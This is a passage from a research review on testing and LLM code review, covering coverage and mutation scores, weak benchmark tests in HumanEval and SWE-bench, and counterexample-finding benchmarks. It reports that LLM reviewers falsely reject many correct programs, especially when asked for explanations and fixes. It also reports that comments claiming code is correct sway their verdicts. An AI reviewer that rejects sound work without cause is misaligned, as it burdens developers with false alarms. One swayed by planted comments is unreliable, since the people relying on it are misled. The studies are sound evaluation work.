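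### Correct code and faulty code

Two earlier studies, one of coverage and one of mutation scores, had cast doubt on both measures for tests that people write. Larger suites tend to score higher and find more faults, and when the researchers compared suites of the same size, much of the link between the scores and fault detection disappeared. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis for tests that models write. They used the same 318 Java methods and 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, as in their work on misguided tests. The models wrote 101,123 tests, some from the corrected methods and some from the faulty ones.

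When the models were given correct code, those whose tests had higher coverage and mutation scores also tended to find more of the real faults. Across the 13 sets of results, the correlation with fault detection was 0.86 for branch coverage, 0.86 for the mutation score and 0.62 for line coverage, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. With every suite cut to ten tests, the correlations for branch coverage and mutation score were still 0.86 and 0.83. Counting only mutants in code that the tests had run lowered the mutation score's correlation to 0.49, which was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the mutation score's correlation with fault detection came from whether the tests reached the relevant code.

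These correlations compare models and rest on only 13 points. Zhao and colleagues also repeatedly drew 100 methods at random and compared the suites a single model had written for them. In those comparisons, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was typically below 0.2. So branch coverage may help in choosing between two models, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular suite from one of them is good.

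When the models were given faulty code, coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for this case because that would have required discarding the tests that exposed the faults. The weak correlation fits the models' tendency to take expected results from the code, since a test that runs the faulty part may then expect the faulty result.

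### Triggered but not detected

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, from September 2026, tested the scores on code written by models. The five models from Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, including GPT-5-mini, wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from the same three collections and a fourth. They wrote about half of the programs from descriptions with deliberate defects, such as missing details. Of the 73,785 faulty programs, the researchers discarded 43,272 because their faults were too easy to trigger. From the rest, they kept only the program with the hardest fault to trigger for each task and model, which left 6,066.

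They then took a pool of model-written tests for each faulty program and drew from it at random, keeping a test only if it raised the chosen score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. They did this 100 times for each score. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task collection, the results were:

| Score that the suite maximised | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
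| Line coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The suites triggered few of the faults partly because hard faults were chosen. That choice doesn't as easily explain why the suites detected only about one in twenty of the faults they did trigger. The main problem seems to have been wrong expected results, as in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, where coverage didn't explain the differences in detection either.

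The researchers next had a model work out new expected results from the task description without seeing the code. In the suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose from 1.8% to about 8.5%. It rose most for GPT-5-mini's programs on the BigCodeBench tasks, from 1% to 28.6%. The paper reports no change for suites chosen by line or branch coverage. This is odd because many of those suites also contained revealing inputs, so better expected results should have helped them.

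None of the scores helped much in deciding which tests to look at first, either. For a given number of tests, suites chosen by score did not trigger many more faults than suites chosen at random, although the mutation score had a modest advantage on BigCodeBench.

### Benchmarks that accept wrong answers

A benchmark for programming models is a fixed set of tasks, usually with tests that check whether a model's code is correct. If the tests are weak, the benchmark accepts wrong programs and the model's score is too high. HumanEval, a collection of Python tasks, had an average of 9.6 tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used a system called EvalPlus to strengthen the benchmark, producing HumanEval+.

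EvalPlus gave ChatGPT a correct solution and some of the existing inputs for each task, and ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs. EvalPlus then altered these automatically, for example by repeating an item in a list or adding 1 to a number, and removed any that the task didn't permit. The researchers took the expected results from correct solutions, which they rewrote for 18 tasks because HumanEval's own were faulty. One faulty solution rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date.

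One task was to return the sorted, distinct items that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's solution sorted the items and then turned them into a Python set, which doesn't keep their order. It passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

With an average of 764 tests per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Liu and colleagues also built much smaller suites by adding to the original tests only enough new ones to match the full set by some measure:

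| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4 solutions accepted, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 145 |
| Enough to match the full set's branch coverage | 11.3 | 141 |
| Enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 136 |
| Enough to catch the same wrong solutions from other models | 13.8 | 129 |
| Full set | 764.1 | 125 |

The full set exposed 20 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. Tests chosen to match its branch coverage exposed only four of them, and tests chosen to match its mutation score exposed nine, while the tests that caught other models' mistakes exposed 16. The expected results were equally reliable in all the enlarged suites, so these differences come from the test inputs. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the comparison still shows that two suites can have the same coverage and catch very different numbers of wrong solutions.

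Newer benchmarks use real software. SWE-bench gives a model a report of a problem in an open-source Python project and asks for a patch, a code change that fixes the problem. The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they made their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that human developers have checked.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three tools' patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed tests that the developers had already written but the benchmark didn't run. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the fix.

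In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. A tool's patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

A difference from the developers' fix doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. When Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches, they judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, warns against counting every such difference as an error, because the developers' fix may include choices that the task didn't require.

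Sometimes a benchmark counts a wrong patch as passing because its software misreads the test results. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 345 wrong patches that two versions of SWE-bench had counted as passing. Some passed because a test was too narrow. For seaborn, a charting library, the test for missing data covered only the case where both the x and y values were missing, so a patch passed even though it stopped with an error when only one was missing. But the researchers found 143 of the wrong patches by repairing the program that reads the test logs.

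*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) reported the largest correction. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, 2,184 (19.8%) failed its new tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Yu and colleagues first had GPT-5 write a basic set of tests, which rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that the basic set hadn't run raised the number of tasks only to 198. They then had the model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to reject those patches. This raised the number to 251. As with EvalPlus, realistic wrong answers were a better guide to missing tests than unrun lines.

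Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. On 53 tasks, the new tests required patches to match details of the developers' fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%. Some of these rejections may also be mistaken, so the true share of wrong patches is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be small. The same weakness in tests can also lead to wrong labels on programs in benchmarks for code reviewers.

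OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for a different reason. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decision to concern that models had seen the tasks in training. Tests can be weak even when a task is entirely new.

### What a score has to compare

A score can show that a test could have revealed a fault only if the score is based on comparing the faulty program with the intended behaviour. The test must fail on that program because the test's expected result matches the specification and the program's output doesn't.

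Benchmarks for test writing often approximate this by requiring fault-revealing tests, using the developers' fix as the corrected program. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether tests that meet this standard also judge other patches correctly. It collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met the usual standard on 59.3% of the tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.2% of the tasks.

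That is a very demanding standard, since one mistake in more than 130 patches is enough to fail a task. But GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also had a problem on average, because they rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. A patch counts as correct here if it passed the benchmark's official tests, which may themselves be mistaken.

The second-largest function shows how a test can meet the usual standard and still be wrong. Suppose a programmer repairs the function so that it returns nothing for `[5, 5]`. A test that expects this result will fail on the faulty function, which returns 5, and pass on the repaired one. But the specification doesn't say what should happen in this case, and an equally good repair might stop with an error. The test would wrongly reject that repair. A test that expects 3 from `[5, 3, 5]` fails on the faulty function and passes on both repairs,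 because the specification determines the answer.

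## Do claims about the code and the wording of the request change a model's verdict?

Many review tools ask a language model whether a program meets its specification, without writing tests. The model may accept a faulty program (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Its verdict can also change because of things that don't affect how the program behaves, such as a comment in the code or a request to explain the answer.

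### Stricter or better

Suppose a model reviews 100 faulty programs and 100 correct ones, and a new prompt halves the number of faulty programs it accepts, from 20 to 10. Whether the new prompt is an improvement depends on what happens to the correct programs:

| Reviewer | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the old prompt | 20 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
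| Same ability, stricter threshold | 10 | 34 | 1.68 | −0.44 |
| Same ability, more lenient threshold | 34 | 10 | 1.68 | 0.44 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 10 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied to models that check other models' work. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting, and a negative value means that it leans towards rejection. If *H* is the share of faulty programs that the reviewer rejects and *F* is the share of correct programs that it rejects, then:

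*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. In the second row of the table, the reviewer rejects all programs more readily. It catches 10 more faults and wrongly rejects 14 more correct programs, but it is no better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. A study that counts only the faults caught can't distinguish this result from the one in the last row.

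### Comments that vouch for the code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether models change their verdicts when only the surface of a program changes. They took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages, with one correct and one faulty solution to each. They removed the existing comments and then altered the programs in six ways that left their behaviour the same. The six models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs changed as follows:

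| Change to the program | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| A comment declares the code correct | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| A comment implies that an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 15.4% |
| Random letters replace the variable names | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| An extra function that the program never uses | 32.8% | 22.3% |
| A comment implies that a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 20.4% |
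| Comments misdescribe the task | 17.5% | 39.5% |

Every change reduced one error and increased the other, except the comment about an expert, which had little effect. Calculated from these figures, *d*′ is 1.36 for the unaltered programs and between 1.20 and 1.44 for the rest. GPT-4o's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones therefore stayed much the same, while its threshold changed a lot.

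The other models' verdicts mostly shifted in the same directions. A comment declaring the code correct made the models more lenient, and changed Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by an average of 24.7 percentage points. Comments that misdescribed the task made models stricter in all cases but one, with an average change of 15.3 points. A comment implying that a beginner wrote the code made them stricter in 95% of cases, but the change was smaller (5.6 points). Random variable names usually made them more lenient (4.3 points), and the unused function didn't shift verdicts in a consistent direction (3.1 points). Larger models weren't consistently less affected. GPT-4o changed more than GPT-4o mini when comments misdescribed the task.

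A human reviewer might reasonably object to a comment that misdescribes the code, but the question was only whether the program met the problem's requirements. The models evidently used the comments to help judge whether it did.

Asking for more careful work did not solve the problem. The models already reasoned step by step before giving these verdicts. When Moon and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging the Python programs, the comment declaring the code correct still raised its false acceptances by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 before. The model's accuracy on unaltered programs also fell from about 72% to 67%. Only the prompt changed, so the model apparently had to predict the test results itself and could get them wrong.

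Current models may be harder to sway. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a 100-sample benchmark in which Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, though a benchmark that small could miss a modest effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that in security review, reassuring or alarming context changed how readily eight models flagged code but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

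Claims of careful checking can also make a reviewer reject more correct work. Chen and colleagues asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria, using reviews of the restaurants. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had checked them. The models caught at least 99% of the errors with or without such an account, even when it falsely stated that the criterion in question had been verified. But longer accounts made some models reject more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of them to rejecting 96%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. The three open models may have treated each extra claim as something else to verify. These tasks were much easier than most code review because the restaurant reviews always contained the evidence of any error.

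### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested whether a model's verdict on code changes when it is also asked to explain the verdict or correct the code. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct solutions to more than 700 Python tasks, with one of three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, and the second also asked for an explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

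GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with the first prompt, 22.0% with the second and 11.0% with the third. The other two models changed much less. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose to 72.0% when a further prompt had it list what the specification required and check the code against each item, and to 85.4% when another had it describe the required behaviour and the code's actual behaviour separately and then compare them. But every program in the study was correct, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. These two prompts may have helped GPT-4o understand the code or only made it more lenient.

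The follow-up, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, added a faulty version of every program. Five models reviewed both versions of tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small collection of algorithms with known faults. On HumanEval, the richest prompt had these effects:

| Model | Faulty accepted: verdict only | Faulty accepted: with explanation and fix | Correct rejected: verdict only | Correct rejected: with explanation and fix |
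|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0% | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 6.7% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.1% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 84.1% |

All five models became stricter. GPT-4o accepted four fewer faulty programs and rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

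Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 of these rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed a mistake in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the specification, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, and in 12% it misread the specification. A reviewer would be adding a requirement, for example, if it looked beyond the supplied examples and rejected a correct second-largest function for not raising a special error on an empty list, when the specification leaves that case open.

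Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o's did so 61 times, and in 93% of those cases the model rejected a program and then explained why it was correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting a program and then describing a defect in it.

One remedy, Jin and Chen's filter, was to run the proposed fix as well as the original program. The filter changed the verdict to "yes" if the original passed the available tests and the fix failed them. It also did so if both passed and gave the same outputs on further generated inputs, since the fix was then evidently unnecessary. On HumanEval, this reduced the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose slightly for most models. The method needs tests good enough to show which of the two programs is right.

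### When the "correct" programs were wrong

All these rates assume that the programs labelled correct really are correct. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study in November 2026 and checked that assumption. The six reviewers were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1. Farrag gave them the original prompts with the original Python programs and with Java versions of the HumanEval tasks.

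The code that the earlier study had released for checking the programs turned out not to run one benchmark's tests. For every MBPP task it defined a function containing three assertions, but it never called that function. For the second-largest function, the equivalent would be:

```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([7, 8, 9]) == 8
    assert candidate([5, 5, 3]) == 3
```

Python loads this definition without error but makes no comparisons until another line calls `check(second_largest)`, so every MBPP program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, none of the faulty programs passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones failed. Those 533 included only 91 different programs, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times.

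Some programs were also wrongly labelled faulty. More than half of the distinct MBPP programs labelled faulty didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. Twenty-eight of them were identical to an apparently correct program except for the indentation. A model that followed the instructions and accepted one of these would have been marked wrong.

Farrag ran the programs against the strongest public tests available and kept the 1,036 whose labels agreed with the results. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of the correct programs in this set when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The average increase was 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). All six models rejected more correct programs when asked for the additional output, with increases from 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for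 Qwen 3.8 Flash.

Many of the remaining rejections that the benchmark counted as mistakes were right. Farrag found counterexamples, using inputs that the specifications allowed, to 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct. One part of this search covered every rejected program not already known to be defective. Of these, 39 turned out to have faults, and for 29 of the 39 a reviewer had named the fault when rejecting the program. The inputs on which programs and their proposed fixes gave different results included negative numbers, very large integers, text with unusual characters and lists with repeated values, none of which appeared in the examples.

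After correcting the labels, Farrag found 3.7% false rejections when reviewers were asked for a verdict alone and 5.9% when they were also asked for an explanation and a fix. The reviewers accepted 1.0% and 0.8% of the faulty programs, respectively. They were already catching almost all the faults, so a stricter threshold could catch few more.

The corrected rates also depend on whether programs that fail only at a numeric limit are considered acceptable. Twenty-nine of the 79 programs failed only in this way, for example when a number was too large for Java to store. Counting them as acceptable would put the false rejection rates at 5.0% and 8.7%. The search concentrated on programs that a model had rejected, so some programs that every model accepted probably still contain undetected faults. Removing those programs too would raise the rates slightly.

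Wrong labels explain only part of the gap between the two studies. When Farrag scored the new answers by the original method, mistakes included, the richest prompt produced a false rejection rate of 20.3%, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. The models, their settings and the way of accessing them had all changed, so the contribution of each is unknown. Better models may explain some of the difference. With the richest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

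### What a false rejection costs

How much time false rejections waste depends on how common faults are. If a share *b* of the programs is faulty, the share of rejections that are mistaken is:

(1 − *b*)*F* ÷ [(1 − *b*)*F* + *bH*]

Suppose that 10 of every 100 programs are faulty. Farrag's corrected rates then lead to these results:

| Per 100 programs | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
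|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes that pass the task's tests | None requested | 9.2 |

With the richer prompt, about a third of the rejections are mistaken. If only one program in 100 were faulty, a reviewer with the same error rates would be wrong in about 85% of its rejections. At the average rates from the original study, a similar share of rejections would be mistaken with ten faulty programs in 100, because the reviewer would reject about 55 correct programs and nine faulty ones. A developer may soon stop reading the warnings if six out of seven are false.

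In exchange for the two extra false rejections, the developer gets a proposed fix and an explanation of the fault. The proposed fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of the reviews that correctly rejected a faulty program. On the two strongest sets of tests the figure was 85.1%, so some of the fixes that passed weaker tests probably had faults those tests missed. In an exploratory check, other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault.

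The fixes are riskier when the original program is correct. Of 121 fixes to programs that still seemed correct after the labels were adjudicated, 35 failed the tests or didn't run, so a developer who accepted every suggestion would introduce new faults. It may be better to ask for a verdict first and request a fix only if the model rejects the program, but Farrag didn't test this.

Showing the reviewers how the program performed on the specification's own examples made little difference. On the audited programs, it reduced false rejections by 1.5 points and false acceptances by half a point. With the corrected labels, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points, which could have been due to chance. One would expect this if faulty and correct programs usually give the same answers on those examples.

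Letting a model run code didn't guarantee a useful test either. Farrag also gave the HumanEval programs to a coding agent that used GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own fix of the submitted program, which can show whether the fix works but not whether the original was faulty.

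### Reasoning before the verdict

Hardware designers face the same choice between missed faults and false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of small hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each pair had a correct and a faulty design for the same specification, and the models saw only one design at a time. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times.

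The usual prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. In 15 cases, a model gave its verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. For instance, Gemma 4 called a design correct, then explained that the design computed the wrong logical operation. When Mahmud asked for the reasoning first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

Mahmud tested the two changes separately on three models that had given short answers. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Telling the models to trace the design step by step, but still give the verdict first, tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by cutting false rejections. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because the answers nearly always agreed.

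This seems to conflict with Jin and Chen's finding that asking for an explanation makes verdicts worse. But their richest prompt also put the verdict first, so a model that doesn't reason before answering would have given its verdict before working out an explanation. Asking for a fix also suggests that something needs fixing, much as a comment about one null value led human reviewers to look for another. Putting the verdict first can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at high effort in Farrag's study, and so presumably reasoned before it answered, yet its false rejections on the audited programs still rose by 7.8 points.

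A model can also reject a faulty program for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty hardware designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so some of its correct rejections were probably luck. Across all 12 models, the real fault was identified in 94% of the correct rejections.

### From short programs to real patches

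Short programs are good for comparing prompts because the researcher can hold the program fixed, change one sentence of the request and attribute the difference in verdicts to that sentence. Short programs are much less reliable for estimating how many faults a reviewer will miss at work, partly because the faults are often planted. Mahmud compared real faults, which models had made when writing the designs, with planted ones in 42 of the same designs. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and only 9 of 504 planted ones, while their false rejections hardly changed. A planted fault usually changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one may be part of code that looks reasonable throughout.

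In larger reviews, the pattern of errors can reverse, with models accepting wrong code more often than they reject correct code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to review 90 patches to Django, a widely used web framework. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests. Fifty-five of the patches were wrong but had passed the benchmark's original tests. Each model worked at three levels of effort and accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every level. Across all models and effort levels, only 27 of the 315 reviews of correct patches, or about 9%, ended in rejection.

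Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faulty hardware designs, but it accepted 51% of the wrong Django patches at high effort and 78% at low effort. The two sets of faults aren't equally hard, since the patches were chosen because they had already passed one set of tests. Higher effort seemed to make the reviews better, not just stricter, because most rejections named the fault that the stronger tests had found, and higher effort led to more of these rejections.

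The labels are less certain here than for short programs. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. A reviewer that accepts one of these patches may have missed a fault, or it may have read the report correctly. With those 32 patches excluded, higher effort no longer clearly helped any of the models.

Reviewers of large patches are not always lenient, either. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models judge patches that GPT-5.4 had written for real projects. One patch was meant to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a certain setting. It checked whether the value was in `(True, False)` and included its own test. But it still accepted 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

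Reviewers that saw only the patches accepted almost all of them, partly because a patch doesn't show what its author left out. Guo and colleagues then added an organised but unverified summary of the requirements and possible omissions. With this summary, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in a preliminary set of 32 cases, but it also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. The summary made the model more likely to reject patches without helping it distinguish defective ones from acceptable ones.

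Results from the projects' official tests did help. On 122 further cases, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches than with the unverified summary, and two judged every case correctly. But the labels came from those same tests, so the reviewers had in effect seen the answers. When Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests with automatic error checks and model-written tests, the process caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the acceptable patches.

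## Can models construct a counterexample when asked for one?

A reviewer who says only that a program is wrong leaves somebody else to find out whether that is true. A counterexample is much easier to check, because anyone with a correct program can run both and compare the results. Let *A* be the program under review and *A*\* a correct one. The task is to find an input *x*\* for which

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the task with a program for packing a bag. The program should choose the items with the greatest total value that stay within a weight limit. It works greedily, taking the item with the most value per kilogram first, then the next best that still fits. Suppose there is one item worth $8 that weighs 7 kg, and three worth $3 that weigh 3 kg each:

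| Weight limit | What the program packs | Best choice | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 kg | The $8 item, total $8 | The same | No |
| 9 kg | The $8 item, total $8 | The three $3 items, total $9 | Yes |
| 10 kg | The $8 item and one $3 item, total $11 | The same | No |

With these four items, 9 kg is the only whole-number limit that exposes the fault. To find that limit, a reviewer has to notice that the program ignores wasted space and then build a case where the wasted 2 kg matter.

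### Submissions that random tests don't break

Contestants on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, can earn points by "hacking" other people's submissions, which means finding inputs that break them. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems. Sinha and colleagues used wrong submissions from the same site for REFUTE, a benchmark they released in February 2025. They prioritised submissions that had passed all the organisers' tests before being hacked.

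They also tried to remove the easy cases. They first dropped the easiest problems, which left 403 wrong submissions. They then had a model write a generator of random inputs from each problem statement alone, ran it for up to a minute against each submission, and discarded the 58 it broke. They discarded another 21 because the programmers had planted a fault, apparently as bait for hackers, which left 324.

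Each model received a problem and a wrong submission, and had to write a program that prints a counterexample. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, breaking 8.9% of the submissions, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Models that could run code, with up to ten attempts, scored no higher than 8.6%. Showing o3-mini a correct program raised its score only to 9.3%. The models didn't have to supply expected results, so mistakes about the right answer can't directly explain the low scores.

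Sinha and colleagues selected submissions that were hard to break, so the gap between 9% and 48% doesn't show that breaking programs is generally harder than solving problems. The models are also nearly two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### One test for each faulty program

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, requires models to write a complete test with an expected result. It contains 173 faulty programs that models had written for 76 contest problems, most of them hard. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of its problem's official tests, with a median of 71%. The most common faults were missing edge cases (32%), wrong conditions (28%) and off-by-one errors (27%). Twelve models wrote the tests, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

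In one version of the experiment, the model knew that the program was faulty. In the other, it first had to judge whether the program was correct, and wrote a test only if it thought not. Bansal and colleagues scored the tests by four criteria, with these averages across the 12 models:

| Criterion | Told of the fault | Had to judge first |
|---|---|---|
| The input is valid | 86.4% | 68.3% |
| The input is valid and the expected result is right | 78.1% | 57.2% |
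| The input is valid and the faulty and correct programs give different results | 63.8% | 55.9% |
| The test meets all these conditions, so it is fault-revealing | 61.3% | 49.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in both versions, producing fault-revealing tests for 79.8% of the programs when it was told of the fault and 75.1% when it first had to judge whether there was one.

Subtracting the scores from one another shows how the other tests failed. Here are the results for models that knew of the fault, with an equivalent test of the second-largest function:

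| Result | Equivalent test | Average | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (weakest) | Claude Opus 4.6 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting 3 | 61.3% | 26.0% | 79.8% |
| Expects the right result, which the faulty program also gives | `[7, 8, 9]`, expecting 8 | 16.8% | 43.4% | 0.6% |
| Expects a wrong result where the faulty program is right | `[7, 8, 9]`, expecting 7 | 5.8% | 14.4% | 4.0% |
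| Triggers the fault but expects a wrong result | `[5, 5, 3]`, expecting 5 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Has no valid input | A list that contains text | 13.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% |

Models had more trouble choosing an input that triggered the fault than giving the correct result for it. On average, about 23% of the tests used a valid input that the faulty program handled correctly, while 2.5% triggered the fault but gave the wrong expected result. When a model found an input that triggered the fault, it gave the right expected result 96% of the time.

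In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, wrong expected results seemed to be the main problem. One probable reason for the difference is that a model told that a program is faulty is less likely to treat the program's output as correct. A model that picks an input because the program will fail on it has probably also worked out the correct output.

The best problem-solvers weren't always the best at exposing faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems but wrote fault-revealing tests for only 68.8% of the programs, even when told they were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 57.9% of the problems but exposed faults in 70.5% of the programs.

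The scores of 9% on REFUTE and 80% on VIBEPASS, a year apart, are not directly comparable because the benchmarks use different kinds of programs. REFUTE favours human-written submissions that had got past the organisers' tests, and excludes any that a minute of random testing could break. Half of the VIBEPASS programs fail at least 29% of their official tests, so inputs that expose them are probably much easier to find. Newer models may well be better at finding counterexamples, but measuring the improvement would require running old and new models on the same programs.

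Finding a counterexample didn't necessarily help a model repair the program. Bansal and colleagues compared repairs in cases where both the model's own test and a supplied one were sound. The models repaired 63.9% of these programs with no test, 64.2% with their own and 57.8% with the supplied one. Perhaps a model that can find such a test can already diagnose the fault well enough to fix it.

### Running the program while looking for a fault

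*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave models more help with the search. Its agent attacks contest submissions that passed the tests in CodeContests+, a public collection, but failed the contests' official tests. The agent can run a submission on a small input to check for a suspected weakness, then write a program that generates a much larger input to exploit it. It can also revise a failed attempt. As in REFUTE, a correct solution supplies the expected result.

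The agent broke 64.8% of the submissions when it used DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini and 35.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. Turning off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate to 23.8%. Removing parts of the agent made less difference. With GPT-5-Mini, the rate fell by 1.5 points without the component that analyses the code and by 4.8 points without the rounds of revision. These rates include crashes and exceeded time or memory limits as well as wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with REFUTE's.

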